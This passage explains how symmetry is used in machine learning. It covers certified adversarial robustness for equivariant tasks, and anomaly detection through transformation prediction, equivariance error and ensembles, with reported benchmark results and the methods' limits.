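In some tasks, the output should change when the input does. If a drone's camera turns, the predicted path of a car across the picture should turn too. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) therefore defines robustness for these equivariant tasks as well as for invariant ones.

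They ask for a measure of input distance that meets three conditions:

1. It doesn't depend on which transformed copy of the altered input one uses.
2. It is never larger than the ordinary distance.
3. It is the largest measure that meets the first two conditions.

For transformations that preserve the ordinary distance, the distance up to symmetry is the only answer. Any measure that meets the first two conditions is at most the ordinary distance from x to each transformed copy of x′, so it can't exceed the smallest of these distances. The smallest distance also meets both conditions.

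Comparing outputs requires undoing the transformation first. A prediction f(x) is robust if, for every x′ within ε of x and every transformation g, the output g⁻¹·f(g·x′) is within δ of f(x). In the drone example, this means altering the picture slightly, turning it, predicting the path, turning the path back, and checking that it is close to the path predicted from the original picture. Choosing whichever rotation makes the two paths match best would be too lenient, because a model that rotated its paths at random would pass.

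This definition is stricter than the usual one when a model lacks the symmetry. If circular shifts count as a symmetry of the task, the fully connected networks that Singla and colleagues tested are not robust on most images, no matter how well they resist pixel attacks.

For an exactly equivariant model, f(g·x′) = g·f(x′), so undoing the transformation gives f(x′) and the definition reduces to the usual one. Schuchardt and colleagues conclude that any existing certificate for an equivariant model also proves robustness in the new sense, provided the model has the same symmetry as the task. This is useful because computing the distance up to symmetry can be very hard.

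The order in which a file lists the points of a point cloud doesn't matter, so the relevant distance between two clouds is measured after matching their points as well as possible. Schuchardt and colleagues smoothed two networks that ignore the order, PointNet and DGCNN, and tested them on ModelNet40, a collection of 40 kinds of object. With σ = 0.05 and no attack, PointNet was 88% accurate and DGCNN 90.4%. With σ = 0.25, the largest certified distance rose to about 0.8, but accuracy fell to 75.5% and 79.9%. The specialised PointNet method 3DVerifier had already certified an average distance of 0.959, and that guarantee now also covers reordered clouds.

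Graphs, which consist of nodes joined by links, have a similar symmetry because the numbering of the nodes is arbitrary. When numbering is ignored, the distance between two graphs is the graph edit distance, the smallest number of insertions and deletions that turns one into the other. Even deciding whether this distance is below a given value is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. An equivariant network makes the calculation unnecessary because a certificate for one numbering also covers all the others.

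Schuchardt and colleagues also gave different edits different weights. On Citeseer, a dataset in which each node has a list of yes-or-no attributes, they certified predictions against attribute changes with a total weight of up to 25. When adding an attribute had a weight of 1, certified accuracy was 6.6%. When it had a weight of 4, which limited an attacker to at most six additions, certified accuracy was 23.4%. Changing the weight of deletions had no noticeable effect, which suggests that the network is much more sensitive to additions.

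When a molecule rotates, the forces predicted for its atoms must rotate with it. Schuchardt and colleagues tested the network DimeNet++ on eight datasets, each for a different molecule, and certified how much the predicted forces could change if the atoms moved by up to 2 femtometres in total. The average bounds were 2 to 13 times smaller than the network's ordinary errors. But 2 femtometres is only about a fifty-thousandth of the length of a carbon-hydrogen bond, so these guarantees cover tiny measurement errors and not deliberate attacks.

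The same test on two other networks shows that models with the same symmetry can differ greatly in robustness. SphereNet was more accurate than SchNet, but its average bounds on the change in force were 0.35 to 1.61 kcal/mol/Å, compared with 0.04 to 0.12 for SchNet. These bounds always lie between the median and the largest change in a set of random samples, so SphereNet's higher bounds reflect greater sensitivity to noise and not just a weaker proof.

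## Detection experiments: using symmetry to recognise unfamiliar inputs

An engineer can also leave the classifier unconstrained and use transformations to check its inputs. For example, a network trained on photographs of dogs can learn to tell an upright dog from one rotated by 90 degrees. It will often get the rotation wrong on images of other things, and the system can then output "don't know" even if the classifier is confident.

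### Predicting the transformation

In *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, Golan and El-Yaniv (2018) train such a detector only on images of a single class. Their 72 transformations each combine an optional mirror flip with one of nine shifts and one of four rotations. They apply all 72 to each training image, label each copy with its transformation, and train a network to predict that label.

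To score a new image x, they transform it in the same k = 72 ways and run the network on each copy. Their simpler score is the average probability that the network gives to the correct transformation:

[p₁(T₁x) + … + p_k(T_k x)]/k.

With only four rotations, a familiar image might get probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.95, for a score of 0.925. An unfamiliar one might get 0.60, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50, for a score of 0.40.

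Their main score also allows for mistakes that are common on familiar images. For each transformation Tᵢ, they fit a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities, to the network's outputs on the training images. If αᵢⱼ are the fitted parameters, the score is

Σᵢ Σⱼ (αᵢⱼ − 1)·log pⱼ(Tᵢx).

An image scores well if the network's outputs for it resemble those for the training images, even where the network tends to confuse two transformations. The simpler score did only slightly worse.

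Golan and El-Yaniv treated each class of a dataset in turn as the familiar one and the other classes as unfamiliar. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a more anomalous score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

| Dataset | Best earlier method | Predicting transformations |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.8% | 86.0% |
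| CIFAR-100, 20 groups of classes | 63.1% | 78.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.8% | 93.5% |
| Cats and dogs | 52.5% | 88.8% |

The method did poorly on some varied groups in CIFAR-100, with 58.0% for invertebrates other than insects and 59.1% for household electrical devices.

*Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2019) improved the method by predicting the rotation, the vertical shift and the horizontal shift separately. This raised the CIFAR-10 average to 90.1%. The paper lists Golan and El-Yaniv's method at 82.3%, not the 86.0% they reported, which makes the gain look larger. A network trained to reject a large collection of unrelated images scored 87.3%, and combining the two approaches gave 95.6%.

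On 30 ImageNet classes, predicting rotations alone gave 65.3%. Adding shifts, resizing and a network better at comparing distant parts of an image raised this to 85.7%. The network trained on unrelated images reached 56.1%.

Rotation prediction can also help an ordinary classifier with many classes. Hendrycks and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 classifier a second output that predicts the rotation from the same features. Their anomaly score combines the rotation error with how close the class probabilities are to uniform. The paper's formula has the wrong sign on the uniformity term, which would make images the classifier is confident about look more anomalous. Averaged over eight kinds of unfamiliar image, the AUROC was 96.2%, compared with 91.4% for softmax confidence.

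### A test with a bounded false-alarm rate

To use a score for detection, the engineer also needs a threshold. *iDECODe* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2022) sets it so that the detector rejects at most a chosen share ε of valid inputs.

The detection score is an equivariance error. If g transforms the input x of a network M and g′ is the matching change in its output, the error is the difference between M(gx) and g′M(x). For a classifier that should be invariant, this can be the squared distance ‖M(gx) − M(x)‖². For images, the score is instead the prediction error of a network trained to predict the transformation.

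They hold back k valid images for calibration and compute each one's error. A new input gets the p-value

P = (number of calibration errors at least as large + 1)/(k + 1),

and the detector rejects it if P is below ε. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the k + 1 errors. With k = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, the detector rejects an input if at most 49 calibration errors are as large as its own. For a valid input, this has probability 50/1,001, or just under 5%.

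The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. With a single set of 1,000 images, the false-alarm rate would typically differ from 5% by about 0.7 percentage points. The guarantee also doesn't cover how many unfamiliar inputs the detector catches. A detector that used a random number as its score would also satisfy it, but would catch only 5% of them.

An unfamiliar image may behave like a familiar one under a single transformation, so Kaur and colleagues add up the errors for several random transformations. When CIFAR-10 was the familiar dataset, using five transformations instead of one raised the AUROC from 92.9% to 95.7% on SVHN and from 72.6% to 78.0% on CIFAR-100.

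The next table compares both papers' methods with softmax confidence. The two softmax columns differ because the papers used different classifiers. Places365 and LSUN contain photographs of scenes.

| Unfamiliar images | Softmax, Hendrycks | Softmax and rotation, Hendrycks | Softmax, Kaur | iDECODe, five transformations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 91.9% | 98.9% | 87.9% | 95.7% |
| Places365 | 87.7% | 92.2% | 83.5% | almost 100% |
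| LSUN | 88.5% | 93.2% | 89.9% | 86.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.2% | 90.9% | 83.1% | 78.0% |

CIFAR-100 is the hardest case for both methods because its photographs are most like those in CIFAR-10. iDECODe did worse there than plain softmax confidence. The method of Hendrycks and colleagues had a higher AUROC than softmax, but was only slightly better at a strict threshold. Catching 95% of the CIFAR-100 images meant rejecting 44.9% of valid CIFAR-10 images, compared with 45.9% for softmax.

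iDECODe did slightly better than earlier methods when only one CIFAR-10 class was familiar, with an average of 91.2%. On sound recordings it averaged only 60.1%, though softmax confidence did worse, with 55.3%.

### Newer detectors

*GEPC* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. At each step, the network estimates how to change every pixel to make the noisy image more probable. If the training images are equally likely in every orientation, these changes should rotate with the image. GEPC transforms a noisy image, computes the changes, undoes the transformation on them, and measures how much they differ from the changes for the untransformed image.

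GEPC averaged 90.8% AUROC over nine pairs of datasets. MSMA, an older diffusion method that doesn't use symmetry, averaged 92.8% with the same diffusion model. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one, GEPC scored 55.4%, and none of the other diffusion methods scored above 61.5%.

A few months later, the same group found a better way to use diffusion models, which involves no symmetry. The method in *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) adds a little noise to an image, reads the network's internal features, and compares them with typical values for familiar images. When all methods used the same diffusion models and data, it averaged 88.7% and 91.6% on two types of model, while GEPC averaged 61.6% and 77.4%. It also needed one pass through the network per image instead of eight.

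Transformation checks are still used alongside other signals. *TriScore* (2026) compares all of a classifier's class probabilities for an image, its mirror image and a slightly cropped copy, because the probabilities can change even when the predicted label or the entropy stays the same. It combines the result with a score computed from the logits and a test of the decision boundary.

### Ensembles that obey the symmetry everywhere

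iDECODe relies on a network learning a symmetry near its training data but not elsewhere. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, prove that this can fail if one averages many networks. They consider infinitely wide networks with random initial weights, each trained on every transformed copy of the data. The average of all such networks is exactly equivariant for every input, at every stage of training, although the individual networks are not.

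For an invariant task, the proof starts from a formula for the average output after training time t,

f(x) = Θ(x, X)·A_t·Y,

where X contains the augmented training inputs and Y their labels. The kernel Θ measures how strongly training on one input changes the output at another, and the matrix A_t depends on the training inputs and time.

1. Transforming both inputs leaves Θ unchanged, so transforming x has the same effect as applying the inverse transformation to every training input.
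2. The training set already contains all the transformed copies, so this only changes their order.
3. Reordering the inputs is equivalent to reordering the labels. All copies of an image have the same label, so the output stays the same.

None of these steps requires x to resemble the training data.

*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends the result to networks of finite width trained on randomly transformed examples. For any weight setting, the architecture must allow a transformed setting that gives the same output at x as the original gives at gx. For quarter turns, for example, rotating a convolutional filter must leave its shape unchanged. If the two settings are equally likely at the start, augmentation keeps them equally likely throughout training, so the average output is the same at x and gx.

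Real ensembles come close to this. Gerken and Kessel trained networks to predict the energy of a small grid of magnetic spins. Rotating the grid by a quarter turn doesn't change its energy. On inputs far outside the training data, individual networks' predictions varied between rotations by about 82% of a typical energy, while a large ensemble's average prediction varied by about 0.8%.

In another experiment, classifiers trained on clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST were tested on handwritten digits, an entirely unfamiliar kind of input, each shown in four orientations. An ensemble of 100 networks gave the original's label to an average of 3.85 of the four orientations, counting the original, compared with 3.41 without an ensemble. The ensemble therefore gave about 95% of the rotated copies the same label as the original, so a consistent label from an ensemble's averaged output is not evidence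 that the input is familiar.

Comparing predicted probabilities across orientations of an image can reveal more than comparing labels. In *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, an ensemble of 1,000 networks trained on MNIST gave the same label to, on average, 3.89 of the four orientations of a CIFAR-10 photograph. But the predicted probabilities typically differed more than seven times as much between orientations as they did on MNIST. A detector could use this difference, although according to the paper's theorem, it vanishes as the ensemble grows.

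Disagreement between the individual networks can still be used as a signal. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026) notes that the ensemble result implies little about a single model, so checking one network's consistency can still work. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Dong, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) derives conditions under which BNNs trained by variational inference become exactly equivariant, so a consistency check on their averaged predictions could have the same problem.

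This kind of check can't detect unfamiliar inputs if the network has an exact built-in symmetry, because its equivariance error is zero on every input. Rotation prediction also fails if the features are invariant to quarter turns, because the network then gives the same four probabilities to all four rotated copies of an image. These probabilities add up to 1, so the average probability of the correct rotation is always one quarter. An engineer who builds in a symmetry therefore needs a separate detector without that symmetry, or one that uses other transformations.

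### What a symmetry check misses

Even an unconstrained classifier can be consistent far from its training data. In the two-point example, the classifier with weights (5, 5) gives opposite answers at (0, 10) and its flipped copy (0, −10), so a consistency check detects the false confidence. But (10, 0) is its own flipped copy, so every classifier is consistent there, even though the point is 9 away from the nearest training example.

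A detector based on rotation prediction may reject valid photographs of rotationally symmetric objects. A round plate photographed from above looks the same after a quarter turn, so the network can't predict its rotation better than chance. If every object in the familiar class is symmetric in this way, the network can't learn the task at all.

Golan and El-Yaniv trained a network only to recognise whether a handwritten digit had been flipped horizontally. With 8 as the familiar digit and 3 as the unfamiliar one, the AUROC was 64.6%, because an 8 looks much the same when flipped. With the digits swapped, it was 95.7%. Replacing the flip with a 7-pixel shift raised the 64.6% to 91.9%.

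Rotation prediction also requires images with a usual way up. Photographs of galaxies have none, so even the best possible network would guess the rotation correctly only a quarter of the time. A symmetry that is ideal to build into a classifier can therefore be useless for this kind of detector.

GEPC has a related limit. Rouzoumka and colleagues split its expected score into two parts, one from asymmetry in the test images and one from the network's errors. If a collection of unfamiliar images has the assumed symmetry, the first part is zero, and GEPC can detect those images only if the network's errors are less consistent on them than on familiar images.

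Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, prove a similar result for AI models that read charts. Suppose a model reads every value 10% too high. Changing the chart's colours doesn't expose the error, because the answer stays the same, as it should. Doubling the data doesn't expose it either, because the answer correctly doubles. Adding 5 to every value does, because the answer rises by 5.5 instead of 5. In general, a consistency check misses a consistent error if applying the error before or after the expected change gives the same result. This is true of every consistent error when the answer is supposed to stay the same.

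### Tests against deliberate attacks

The unfamiliar images in these benchmarks come from other datasets, and nobody chose them to fool the detector. Kaur and colleagues also tested iDECODe on CIFAR-10 images altered by four standard attacks, and its AUROC was between 95.0% and 96.6%. But the attacks were designed against two separate classifiers, without accounting for the detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could also try to keep its equivariance error low.

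Hendrycks and colleagues found that predicting rotations during adversarial training made a CIFAR-10 classifier more robust. Its accuracy under PGD at 8/255 rose from 44.8% to 50.4%, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 84.2% to 83.5%. At test time, the attack targeted only the image classifier, so the experiment didn't test whether the anomaly score would withstand an attack.

Golan and El-Yaniv changed images to raise the detector's score, but only to see what it had learned. They trained a detector on the digit 3 and altered pictures of a 0 in 200 steps. The results looked like a 3, which suggests that the score depends on the digit's shape. However, they show only two pictures and put no limit on the size of the change, so the test doesn't show whether a smaller change could fool the detector while leaving the 0 recognisable.
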